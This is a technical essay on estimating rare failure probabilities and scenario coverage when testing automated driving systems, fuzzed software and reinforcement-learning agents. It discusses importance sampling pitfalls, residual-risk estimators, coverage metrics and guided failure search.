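Importance sampling can correct for a preference for dangerous situations only if the tester knows how likely the sampler was to choose each run. Let *p(x)* be the probability of situation *x* in service, *q(x)* the probability that the sampler chooses it, and *I(x)* equal to 1 if the system fails in that situation and 0 otherwise. The failure probability *μ* is the sum of *p(x)I(x)* over all situations. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q(x)* gives

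*μ* = Σ *q(x)* × [*p(x)*/*q(x)*] × *I(x)*

This is the average value of [*p(x)*/*q(x)*] × *I(x)* when the sampler chooses the situations. The tester therefore gives each failing run a weight of *p(x)*/*q(x)*, adds up the weights and divides by the total number of runs, including those that did not fail.

Suppose fog affects one trip in 1,000, and a car fails on 2% of foggy trips but never in clear weather. Its overall failure probability is 2 in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 trips would contain about ten foggy ones and probably no failures. If the tester instead simulates 5,000 foggy trips and 5,000 clear ones, about 100 runs fail. Each failure is weighted by fog's share of real trips divided by its share of simulated trips, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure probability is then 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 2 in 100,000, which matches the true value.

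If none of the 10,000 runs fails, the estimate is zero and the tester needs a bound instead. The 3/*n* rule works within each half of the sample, provided that the runs there are random draws from that kind of weather. The 5,000 foggy runs limit the failure rate in fog to 3 in 5,000, and since fog is rare, failures in fog can affect at most 6 in 10 million trips overall. The 5,000 clear runs give the same limit for clear weather, but nearly all trips take place in clear weather, so the bound for all trips is about 6 in 10,000. This is twice the bound from 10,000 random trips, because half the runs were spent on fog.

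The derivation divides by *q(x)*, so it does not hold if the system can fail in a situation that the sampler can never choose. Delecki and colleagues state formally that the estimate is unbiased (correct on average) if *q(x)* is above zero wherever a failure can occur in service. If the car in the example also skids on ice and the sampler never produces ice, no number of runs will correct the estimate.

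### An underestimate that the error check misses

Even a sampler that meets this condition can give a badly wrong answer. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove this for a system with one random input, *X*, which follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1). Imagine that *X* is the strength of a gust of wind, positive from the left and negative from the right. The vehicle fails if *X* is above 4 or below −3. The probabilities are

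- above 4: 3.2 × 10⁻⁵
- below −3: 1.35 × 10⁻³
- in total: about 1.4 × 10⁻³

Suppose a search has found the failures above 4 but not those below −3. The tester therefore draws gusts from a bell curve centred on 4, with the same standard deviation. About half of the draws cause a failure, and each failing draw has a weight of e^(8 − 4*x*), which is about 0.0003 at *x* = 4 and smaller at higher values. The estimate settles near 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is the correct probability of a failure above 4, but the total failure probability is about 44 times higher.

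The condition on *q(x)* holds here because a bell curve never reaches zero. The sampler can produce a gust below −3, but only about once in 780 billion draws. Such a draw would have a weight of at least 485 million. The estimate is unbiased only because the very high estimates these draws produce, which the tester will almost certainly never see, offset all the estimates that are too low.

Testers usually check an estimate by how much the weighted results vary. After 10,000 draws, the standard error in this example is about 2% of the estimate, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. The true value is far outside that interval, and more draws would narrow it around the wrong number. Plain sampling would have exposed the mistake, because 10,000 ordinary random gusts would cause about 14 failures, nearly all in gusts from the right.

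The theorem covers the general case, in which failures occur above a threshold *γ* or below −*kγ*, for any *k* between 0 and 3. As *γ* rises and failures become rarer, the estimator's true relative error grows exponentially. But if the number of draws grows only polynomially, the relative error that the tester calculates from the sample also grows only polynomially, with high probability, so the method looks much more efficient than it is.

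The same problem appears in experiments. Arief and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method on a problem with two separate failure regions. This method repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the most dangerous samples found so far. A version that sampled from a single bell curve found only one of the regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its reported relative error was below 5% in most cases.

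Delecki and colleagues tested a variant of the same method on a simulated pendulum that can fall to the left or to the right. The sampler pushed it in only one direction, and the estimate was 54% too low on average. The ten trials gave similar results, so repeating the test would not have revealed the error. The researchers could detect it because they had also run ten million random simulations. Their own sampler, which chooses each push according to the pendulum's current state, found both kinds of fall, and its average error was 4%.

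### Calculating an upper bound instead

In the gust example, the tester could avoid the error by drawing half of the gusts from a curve centred on 4 and half from a curve centred on −3. Arief and colleagues call these centres dominating points. Each is typically the most likely failure in its part of the space. A sampler that covers all of them can estimate the failure probability efficiently. But with a black-box system, the tester cannot know whether the list of dominating points is complete.

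Arief and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound on the failure probability. They use the test runs to identify situations that must be safe, and treat every other situation as a failure. They find the dominating points of this enlarged failure region and use importance sampling to estimate its probability. The enlarged region contains every real failure, so its probability is at least the true failure probability, although the estimate has sampling error.

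One way to conclude that untested situations are safe is to assume a property called orthogonal monotonicity. This means that if the system fails in one situation, it also fails in any situation that is at least as extreme in every variable. Under this assumption, a system that passes in one situation is also safe in any situation that is no more extreme in any variable.

In the gust example, the tester can apply this assumption separately to each side of zero. If the vehicle passes at 3.9 and at −2.9, every gust between those values is safe. The remaining gusts have a total probability of 1.9 × 10⁻³, which is a valid upper bound on the true 1.4 × 10⁻³. If the tester had never tried gusts from the right, all of them would still count as failures and the bound would be above 50%, making the gap in testing obvious.

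With more variables, the region that the runs show to be safe has a jagged edge and far too many dominating points. Arief and colleagues train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary, and adjust it so that it includes only situations the runs have shown to be safe. They tried this on a simulated car following a human-driven car whose acceleration changes at random every four seconds for a minute, which gives 15 variables. The smoother boundary reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42. They calculate that about 1,000 runs, taking 400 seconds in total, would be enough to assess whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million. Plain random sampling would take 3.7 months.

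Arief and colleagues guarantee the bound only for orthogonally monotone problems. They describe the scenario in which the car in front brakes as close to orthogonally monotone, since harder braking generally makes a collision more likely. A left turn across traffic is not, because an oncoming car passes safely if it arrives very early or very late but causes a collision if it arrives in between. A safe run with a long delay therefore does not show that a shorter delay is safe. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), the longer version of their work, also makes clear that the tester must know the distribution of the inputs, even if the system itself is a black box.

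### Estimating residual risk from rare discoveries

Software testers face a similar problem with fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs to try to make another program crash. Böhme describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk was acceptable. Individual security researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

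Böhme proposes borrowing a method from ecology. Ecologists who collect insects in a rainforest cannot catch every species, but they can estimate how likely the next insect is to belong to a new one. In software testing, each input corresponds to an insect, and the behaviour it triggers, such as the path it takes through the program's code, corresponds to its species. If *f*₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once in *n* inputs, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next input triggers a new behaviour is

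*f*₁/*n*

This is because any input in the record, had it come last, would have been a discovery only if no other input had triggered the same behaviour. If each input triggers one behaviour, *f*₁ of the *n* inputs meet this condition, so about *f*₁/*n* of future inputs should also be discoveries. If the fuzzer has found no errors so far, an error would be a new behaviour, so the probability that the next input causes one should be no higher than this estimate.

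If a tester sorts 10,000 random simulated trips by the kind of encounter they contain and 40 kinds appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 0.4% of further trips will contain a new kind. If none of the 10,000 trips ends in a failure, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure probability. The Good–Turing estimate shows whether the tests are still producing new situations, which the number of clean trips does not.

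One objection, which Böhme attributes to the computer scientist John Rushby, is that testers cannot draw any conclusions about software behaviour they have not tested. Rushby compared software with a bridge, which engineers can test at a few critical points because its response to load changes smoothly. A program, however, may treat two almost identical inputs quite differently. The Good–Turing estimate does not depend on smoothness, because it concerns how often new behaviours appear, not which inputs trigger them. It does assume that the inputs keep coming from the same source.

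*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) tested this approach on six programs by running AFL, a widely used fuzzer, for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

The result still applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Böhme gives the example of an Android app that fails when the battery is low. If the fuzzer cannot simulate a low battery, its estimate of residual risk excludes that failure. The estimate also excludes errors that the testing software does not recognise. For a driving system, the estimate would describe the chance of failure on simulated trips, which may differ greatly from the chance on the road.

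### The bias from adaptive search

The calculation also assumes that the fuzzer chooses inputs in the same way throughout. Greybox fuzzers do not, because they keep inputs that reached new parts of the program and produce variations on them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that the probability of discovering a specific error therefore increases over time. The paper calls this adaptive bias and proposes two classes of estimator to deal with it.

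Adversarial searches for driving failures adapt in much the same way. If a genetic algorithm finds an unusual cut-in and then tries a hundred variations on it, that kind of cut-in is no longer a behaviour seen only once. *f*₁ falls, and the estimated risk falls with it, even though the algorithm has not searched anywhere new. To avoid this, a tester can choose some runs without feedback and base the estimate on those.

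The Good–Turing estimate can also be much too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program whose 100th run enters a large section of code for the first time. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, though a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. This number rises only from 2 to 3, so the estimate is 0.03. In tests on eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of Good–Turing's, and with greybox fuzzers its error was up to ten times smaller.

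Overestimating risk wastes testing time, but other errors can make a tester stop too soon. Some testers use related methods to estimate how much of a program's code any input could reach. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier evaluations found these estimates systematically too low. A tester who trusts them may believe the fuzzer has covered nearly everything when much of the code remains untested.

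Such estimators are hard to check because nobody knows how much code is reachable in a large real program. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose generating 100 artificial programs, averaging 100,000 lines each, in which the amount of reachable code is known. They plan to check whether that amount falls within the 90% confidence intervals of 12 estimators.

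A planned experiment on 32 real programs will change the length of the time intervals used to group the inputs, for example from 15 minutes to 60. The length is arbitrary, so changing it should hardly affect a reliable estimate. The paper proposing the experiment has no results from it yet, but cites a 2024 study of mutation testing in which the choice of grouping made similar estimators unreliable.

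Attanayake and colleagues, also in a plan without results, propose to test a rule for deciding when adaptive bias has become negligible. The tester waits until the number of code elements seen once equals the number seen twice. They plan to compare the estimates at that point with those from the same kind of fuzzer running without feedback. They warn that the bias may not shrink steadily and could increase again during a campaign. Until such checks are complete, a low estimate of residual risk from an adaptive search is weak evidence. It is weaker still for driving systems, because all of these studies concern ordinary software.

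### Extrapolating from near-failures

Passing runs can differ in how close they came to failure. A tester can record the shortest time to collision in each run, fit a curve to the most dangerous few per cent, and extend it to zero to estimate the probability of a crash. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record, provides suitable curves. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies the theory to fuzzing that looks for differences in how a program behaves on related inputs.

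Small errors in the curve can greatly change the estimated failure probability. Suppose a danger score follows a bell curve and failure begins 4 standard deviations above the average, which gives a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than the tester's estimate, the failure threshold is only 3.3 standard deviations above the average and the probability is 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than 13 times higher. Runs near the middle of the curve may show little sign of the mistake.

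*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, tests extrapolation on language models. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has some probability of producing a particular harmful output, even if that output does not appear in the test. These probabilities measure how close a query is to causing a failure. Jones and colleagues forecast the share of deployment queries that would exceed a given probability, using evaluation sets in which no query exceeded it.

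They report that they could predict this share effectively in all the settings they tried, but accuracy depended on the method. The more accurate one, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, extrapolates from the most extreme evaluation results. A method based on a log-normal curve moderately underestimated the extreme values, so it severely underestimated how often the behaviour would occur. The gap between the methods was much smaller when they forecast the risk from the single worst query.

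Jones and colleagues could compare their forecasts with results from queries outside the evaluation set. A developer who extrapolates from 10,000 simulated trips to a crash rate of one in 100 million cannot make the same check without running the tests that extrapolation was meant to avoid. The developer can partly check the extrapolation by fitting the curve to a small share of the trips and seeing how well it predicts the closest calls in the rest.

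Extrapolation also requires failures to develop gradually from near-failures. Following another car too closely may produce many close calls before a crash. But if the camera fails to recognise a cyclist on an unusual bicycle, the car may keep a safe distance from every other cyclist and then hit that one. An adversarial search also produces far more close calls than ordinary driving would, so the tester has to weight them, as in importance sampling, before fitting the curve. Even then, the estimate will omit any kind of failure that the search never approached.

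## How much of the world a set of test scenarios covers

A search algorithm can explore only the situations that its scenarios can produce, so testers also measure coverage, which is the share of a defined set of situations that their tests have included. Someone has to decide which situations belong in that set, and the coverage figure depends on that choice.

Alexander and colleagues proposed in 2015 that a coverage measure should be a percentage and that 100% should be reachable in practice. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) explain in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* that these requirements rule out the distance driven, which has no upper limit, and the number of failures found, because nobody knows how many there are.

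### Where scenarios come from

Experts can write a list of scenarios from traffic rules and experience, or a program can assemble one from a model of road layouts and road users. A list omits whatever its writers did not think of, but it can ensure that the tests include a roundabout, which random routes through a simulator may never reach. The ten maps built into the simulator CARLA contain only two roundabouts, as Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*.

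Recorded driving contains events that no expert would have listed, and it shows how often each one happens. But rare events seldom appear in it, and its contents depend on where and when it was recorded. HighD, a public dataset used in several coverage studies, covers more than 40,000 km of driving by cars and lorries. Drones filmed the traffic at six places on German motorways, so the dataset can't supply scenarios with a pedestrian crossing or a left turn across traffic.

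Crash reports concentrate on situations known to be dangerous. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has used them to list the patterns of behaviour that precede crashes. SHRP2, a large American study, put instruments in ordinary people's cars and classified the conflicts they got into. Both sources describe the mistakes of human drivers, so neither has an obvious place for a car that, like the one in *Drivora*, stops in the road because it has misread a speed-limit sign.

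Programs can also generate scenarios, by random variation or with a trained model. They can produce anything the simulator can represent, including situations that no car could survive. Li and colleagues collected several examples. One method gave the other cars random starting positions and constant speeds, and those cars were at fault in all 1,109 accidents it produced. With AV-Fuzzer, the other vehicles caused 151 of 192 accidents. Generated scenarios can also be less varied than they look. DoppelTest produced 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents, but only four of those were distinct. The other 48 repeated them with changes that should not have affected the car's driving.

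### What the percentage counts

The broadest measure is whether each attribute of the ODD, such as rain, darkness or roundabouts, appears in at least one test. Category coverage is the same measure applied to kinds of event, such as a cut-in or an overtaking car. To measure coverage of a parameter's range, testers divide the range into intervals (the other car's speed in steps of 10 km/h, say) and count the intervals they have tried. They can also count combinations, since a test programme with only rainy days and dry nights covers rain and darkness but not rain at night.

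*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) shows how quickly combinations multiply even when every feature is a yes or no. In its example, a car stops at a T-junction before turning left, with oncoming traffic and a pedestrian crossing the road it is turning into. The left turn, the traffic and the pedestrian can each be present or absent, which makes 2³ = 8 classes of scenario. One recording covers one class, or 12.5% of the total. With 30 such features there would be more than a billion classes. Some combinations are impossible, such as overtaking on a road with no room to overtake, and Schallau and colleagues arrange the features in a tree to exclude these from the total.

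Ten parameters with ten values each give 10¹⁰ combinations. At 20 seconds a run, as in the tests by Chang and colleagues, simulating all of them would take one computer about 6,300 years. Software engineers often aim only to cover every pair of values from different parameters, which a well-chosen set of 121 runs can do. The table shows the coverage of those runs as a fraction of different totals.

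| What the denominator counts | Number of cases | Share that the 121 runs cover |
|---|---|---|
| Values of single parameters | 100 | 100% |
| Combinations of two parameters | 4,500 | 100% |
| Combinations of three parameters | 120,000 | 12% at most |
| Combinations of all ten parameters | 10 billion | about 0.000001% |

If the car fails only when it is behind a white lorry on a wet road in low sun, these tests would probably miss the failure, even though they cover 100% of pairs of conditions.

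The ten values are themselves a simplification, because speed is continuous and tests at 30 km/h and 40 km/h leave out every speed in between. Some researchers treat each test as covering a small region around it. In *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) define coverage as the number of different tests the car has passed safely, divided by the minimum number needed for the whole ODD. They assume that everyone agrees how large a region one test covers, which they acknowledge is optimistic. The right size depends on how abruptly the car's behaviour changes, which is one of the things the tests are meant to find out.

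A scenario can also add to the number of tests without testing the system. Li and colleagues describe a car that merges onto a main road while another car approaches at the same constant speed. If a collision requires both cars to be within 5 metres of the merge point at once, it can happen only when their starting distances from that point differ by 10 metres or less. If a tester draws both distances at random between 0 and 100 metres, a car that never reacts to other traffic would pass 81% of the tests. Li and colleagues recommend using only tests that the car would fail if it kept a constant speed.

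### Full coverage of the HighD recordings

De Gelder and colleagues applied several coverage measures to HighD. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the car under test and assumed it could see 100 metres. A program then picked out more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a cut-in or a leading vehicle that slows down. It also attached tags from a list of 18, which describe the types, positions, speeds and manoeuvres of nearby vehicles.

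Their first measure asks whether each tag occurs at least *n* times in each category. If *N(L, C)* is the number of scenarios in category *C* with tag *L*, then

coverage = Σ min(*n*, *N(L, C)*) / (*n* × number of tags × number of categories)

Because of the minimum, a thousand examples of a common combination can't make up for a missing one. This dataset has 18 × 10 = 180 possible combinations, and coverage was 100% for *n* = 10. The rarest combination, in which the car changes lane ahead of another vehicle while a nearby vehicle moves to the right, occurred 12 times. If *n* is raised to 100, nine combinations have fewer than 100 examples, and by their counts coverage falls to about 97%.

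Ten examples are few for a safety claim. A driving policy that passed ten randomly chosen scenarios of one kind could still fail as many as 26% of such scenarios, at 95% confidence. The tags that make up the 180 combinations also don't describe weather, light or the road surface. A developer whose ODD includes rain would have to add tags for it, and coverage would fall below 100% until someone had recorded motorway traffic in the rain.

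A second measure is the share of recorded time that belongs to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, either there was no other vehicle or none was doing anything on the list. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding one more category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the car under test), would raise the figure to 100% without any new recordings. They also point out that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would cover all the recorded time while describing almost nothing about what happened.

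The third measure is the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario. It reached 100% only for vehicles in the same lane and within 10 metres ahead. The share fell when the researchers included the neighbouring lanes, and fell further when they included vehicles two lanes away, which have no main part in any of the ten categories. This result is more useful to a tester than the 100% for tags, because it shows which road users the scenarios leave out. All of these figures describe the recordings from which testers might build scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues did not test a driving policy on them.

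### How much driving it takes to see every type

A tester with a list of scenario types can ask how many scenarios must be recorded before every type has probably appeared. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer et al., 2019) treats this as the coupon collector's problem, a standard puzzle about how many random draws it takes to collect a full set of coupons.

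Suppose there are 1,000 types and all are equally common. The first draw always gives a new type. Once the collector has *k* types, the chance that the next draw is new is (1,000 − *k*)/1,000, so the average wait is 1,000/(1,000 − *k*) draws. Adding up the waits gives

1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,485 draws

If 1,000 types of situation are equally likely, finding the last missing one takes 1,000 draws on average. Traffic is much less even, so the rarest types determine the total number of draws needed. The 3/*n* rule for failures can also be applied to encountering a situation. If one type has a probability of 10⁻⁶ per draw, a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 3 million draws, however quickly the other 999 types appear.

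Hauer and colleagues devised a method for checking whether a set of recordings might lack a scenario type that nobody has seen. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to HighD. The tester adds an imaginary type with a chosen probability, reduces the probabilities of the known types to make room for it, and simulates random draws until every type has appeared. The tester repeats this many times and finds the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the runs. A data set of that size counts as complete for types at least as common as the imaginary one.

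This inference is too optimistic if several types are missing. With 100 unseen types, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶, 3 million draws would miss about five of them on average. The chance of having seen all 100 would be only 0.6%, and raising it to 95% would take about 7.6 million draws. The right number of draws therefore depends on how many types are missing, which the tester doesn't know.

Drawing more recordings does not help if the tester cannot recognise a new type. A person or program has to sort each recording into a type, and may put one that fits no definition well into the nearest type. If the list has a single category for "vehicle ahead slows down", a lorry shedding its load may be counted as another example of an ordinary event. The estimators of residual risk in the previous section do not need a complete list of types, but they also depend on a rule for telling types apart.

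### Categories found by a neural network

Roßberg and colleagues trained a neural network to sort scenes into categories instead of listing the categories by hand. The network compresses three-second scenes from the HighD dataset, each with up to nine vehicles, and assigns each scene to the closest entry in a fixed catalogue, even if the match is poor. The researchers chose catalogues of 64, 128 and 256 entries, and the network used 253 of the 256 entries in the largest. They then calculated how many scenes would be needed for 95% confidence that every category had appeared, including a hypothetical category with a given frequency.

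| Categories in the catalogue | Imaginary type in 1 scene per 1,000 | In 1 per 10,000 | In 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

For the rarest imaginary type, the requirement is close to 300,000 regardless of the catalogue, in line with the 3/*n* rule. For the most common one, moving from 64 to 128 categories increases the requirement almost eightfold, to 29,986, evidently because the larger catalogue contains categories much rarer than one in 1,000. That is about what one would expect if the rarest category contained only one of the 9,841 training scenes.

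Roßberg and colleagues had 14,058 scenes. By their method, that is enough for the 64-category catalogue with an imaginary type that occurs once in 1,000 scenes, but for no other case in the table. Whether the recordings count as complete therefore depends on how finely someone divides them. Using too few categories puts scenes that call for different driving in the same category. Roßberg and colleagues say there is no reliable way yet to choose the best number of categories.

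The study's figures are rough for two reasons. The calculation required trillions of simulated collections, but the researchers ran 100,000. They also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common. On a real motorway most cars stay in lane most of the time, so the category frequencies and the number of scenes needed would be different.

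### Comparing simulated traffic with real traffic

Another option is to measure how much of real traffic the simulated traffic covers. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents each scene as a graph, in which the points are road users and the links show that one is following another, driving alongside it or coming the other way. Mühlenstädt and Bause drew 18 small graphs by hand for common patterns, such as a cut-in or a line of vehicles at an intersection. A program then checked whether each pattern occurred in each scene's graph.

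The study used 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, a set of recordings from six American cities, and 2,050 scenes of computer-controlled traffic in CARLA. The 18 patterns covered 62% of the points in the graphs, which represent road users. The other 38% took part in nothing that the patterns describe, so a developer who reported that tests had covered all 18 patterns would be leaving those road users out.

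Some traffic patterns were much rarer in the simulated scenes than in the real ones. A cut-out at an intersection (a leading vehicle leaves the lane and exposes whatever is in front of it) appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Oncoming traffic at an intersection appeared in 9.1% of the real scenes and 2.6% of the simulated ones. The simplest pattern, one vehicle following another, was more common in the simulation, at 42.3% against 31.8%. Speeds also differed within some patterns. Where a car had both a leading vehicle and a neighbour, for example, the simulation had very few neighbours travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second.

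These gaps come from the script that generated the traffic, and a developer could write a better one. The method is useful because it shows the developer which scenarios to add. But it measures coverage against only 17,000 scenes from six cities, and it cannot reveal a situation missing from both sets.

Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a network to turn each graph into a list of 192 numbers, so that similar scenes lie close together. A tester can then look for real scenes that have no simulated scene nearby, without first listing patterns by hand. But the tester has to decide how close a simulated scene must be to count as nearby, much as Roßberg and colleagues had to choose the number of categories.

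### Errors in the labels

People cannot label every scene in tens of thousands of recordings, so programs do it and make mistakes. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) used 90,000 scenes from the fleet of Nuro, an American self-driving company. Its denominator was 68 types of conflict from the SHRP2 study. A vision-language model learned from 8,000 labelled scenes to identify the conflicts in each scene, then labelled 80,000 more. A much smaller network learned to reproduce its labels from data that the car's software had already computed.

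The smaller network takes about 7 seconds per scene, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for a person. On 2,000 test scenes, 82% of the conflicts it reported were in the reference labels, and it found 79% of the conflicts in those labels. Both figures are averages across groups of conflicts. The labels came from a largely automated tool that experts had designed.

Error rates like these matter most for rare conflicts. If a type of conflict never occurs in 12,000 scenes, but the network wrongly reports it in one scene per thousand, the coverage report will show 12 examples. Missed conflicts make coverage look too low. De Gelder and colleagues give the same warning about their own program for detecting scenarios. A person can check the few examples of each rare type, which takes far less time than labelling the whole set.

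Measured coverage also depends on which scenario types are counted. Yildiz and colleagues left out the SHRP2 groups for single-vehicle incidents and for reversing, so a fleet could cover all 68 types without a scene in which a car drives off the road with no other vehicle involved.

### Counting neurons instead of situations

Engineers have also looked inside the driving system for a total against which to measure coverage. In ordinary software, they measure the share of a program's lines that the tests run. The equivalent for neural networks is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. Neurons are easy to count, but a neuron does not correspond to a situation on the road. Harel-Canada and colleagues, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), found that raising neuron coverage led to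 tests that detected fewer defects and looked less natural. High neuron coverage is therefore poor evidence that a network has been tested under a wide range of conditions.

### When passing one test does not imply passing another

All the measures that count situations use one test to represent many. If a car passes with 30 metres to spare, testers assume it would also pass with 40. If it completes a manoeuvre, they assume it could also finish from any point along the way. Li and colleagues call the first property rationality and the second determinacy, and they tested eight openly available driving systems for both. Four (Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots of the simulators CARLA and LGSVL) have separate modules for tasks such as planning. The other four (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) rely on neural networks all the way from sensor input to steering.

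The car under test approaches a point where its route meets that of a vehicle with priority, which is travelling at the speed limit. Farther along the car's own route, another vehicle is standing still. To go first safely, the car has to meet two conditions:

- it reaches the meeting point before the vehicle with priority does
- it can still stop before it reaches the stationary vehicle

The testers can use the car's acceleration and braking to calculate the smallest distances to the two vehicles at which it can go first safely. Any way of driving that is safe at those distances is also safe at greater ones. A rational system that goes first safely at the smallest distances should therefore pass at all greater ones, so a handful of tests would cover the whole range.

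Five of the eight systems broke this rule by passing a harder test and failing an easier one. Such failures made up between 1.7% and 7.3% of the test cases in the types of scenario where they occurred. They affected all four neural-network systems but only one of the modular ones, Apollo, when it changed lanes. Irrelevant details could also change the outcome. LMDrive merged ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point, but waited when the testers added a second vehicle behind the first, at 45 metres.

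Determinacy was even rarer. Seven of the eight systems lacked it when braking, and all eight lacked it when accelerating. In one run, Apollo braked from 30 metres per second to a stop, passing through 27.5 on the way. When a new run started at 27.5, Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop than it had from that speed in the first run. In another case, the CARLA autopilot started at 5 metres per second and crossed safely ahead of a vehicle 27.6 metres away. Partway through, it was travelling at 6.3 metres per second and the other vehicle was 20.75 metres away. When the testers started a new run from that state, the autopilot accelerated more gently and the two vehicles collided.

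Arief and colleagues' upper bound requires orthogonal monotonicity, which a system lacks if it passes a hard test but fails an easier one. For such a system, the situations that their method marks as safe may include failures. Li and colleagues' results suggest that testers should check for this property even in a simple merge.

Li and colleagues put the reliability required of driving systems at about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and think developers cannot currently guarantee this unless they design the systems to be rational and determinate. They think developers could do so for modular systems, but find it hard to imagine how anyone could ensure rationality in an end-to-end neural network. Their evidence comes from open systems in simulation, so commercial driverless cars may do better or worse.

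The conclusion applies to arguments that extend one pass to untested situations, but not to statistical claims about the failure probability, which do not need that step. If testers draw whole trips at random from the operational distribution, erratic behaviour appears in the sample as often as it does in service. The 3/*n* rule then applies even if passing one trip implies nothing about the next. Li and colleagues instead object to statistical testing because published figures often do not show how well the test conditions match real ones.

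Indeterminacy can still distort a statistical test if its simulations start too late. To save computing time, testers often start a simulation a few seconds before the critical moment, with every vehicle at its recorded position and speed. One such run of the CARLA autopilot ended in a collision, although the full manoeuvre through the same positions and speeds did not. Starting late could equally hide a crash. Testers can check for this error by running a sample of the scenarios from much earlier and comparing the results.

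## Experiments on agents that had passed earlier tests

The surest way to find failures that earlier tests missed is to retest the same agent with a stronger method. Researchers have done this with simulated robots and cars, and most thoroughly with programs that play the board game Go.

### Random and guided tests of the same agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested two kinds of agent at the AI company DeepMind, both trained by reinforcement learning. One had to keep a simulated human body standing from a random starting pose, and failed if the head dropped below a set height. The other drove a simulated car on randomly generated tracks, and failed if it hit a wall. The researchers compared random testing with a search guided by a failure predictor, using five agents of each kind. The table gives the average number of episodes (single runs) needed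 to find one failure, for the median agent and, in brackets, for the agents whose failures were easiest and hardest to find.

| Agent | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |

The humanoid controllers had trained for about 300,000 episodes. A tester who ran 10,000 random episodes on the median controller would have had a 91% chance of seeing no failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester would have needed about 330,000 episodes, more than the controller had trained for. Random testing took an average of 77 hours of computing time to find a fall, while the guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

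The 3/*n* rule would have given this tester a correct upper bound of 3 in 10,000, well above the true rate of about 1 in 110,000. Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling to get a failure probability from the guided tests. They needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

A failure predictor is hard to train on an agent that almost never fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore used the training log, which recorded the starting situations and outcomes of earlier versions of the agent that had failed often. They trained a neural network on this log to estimate the probability of failure from the starting situation and the stage of training. To test the final agent, they repeatedly drew a batch of situations at random and ran only the one with the highest predicted probability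 of failure, until the agent failed. Every situation came from the usual distribution of starting situations, so each failure could have happened in ordinary use.

The method assumes that old and new versions fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which the failure probability is a product:

*f*(*x*, *θ*) = *g*(*x*) × *h*(*θ*)

Here *x* is the situation, *θ* is the version of the agent, *g* measures how hard the situation is and *h* measures how prone the version is to failing. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it supplies examples for learning *g* 1,000 times faster. The search works even if the estimate of *h* for the final version is far off, because the ranking of situations depends only on *g*. The method breaks down if the final agent fails where earlier versions succeeded. For example, a controller that has learned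 a new way of balancing might fall from poses that used to be easy.

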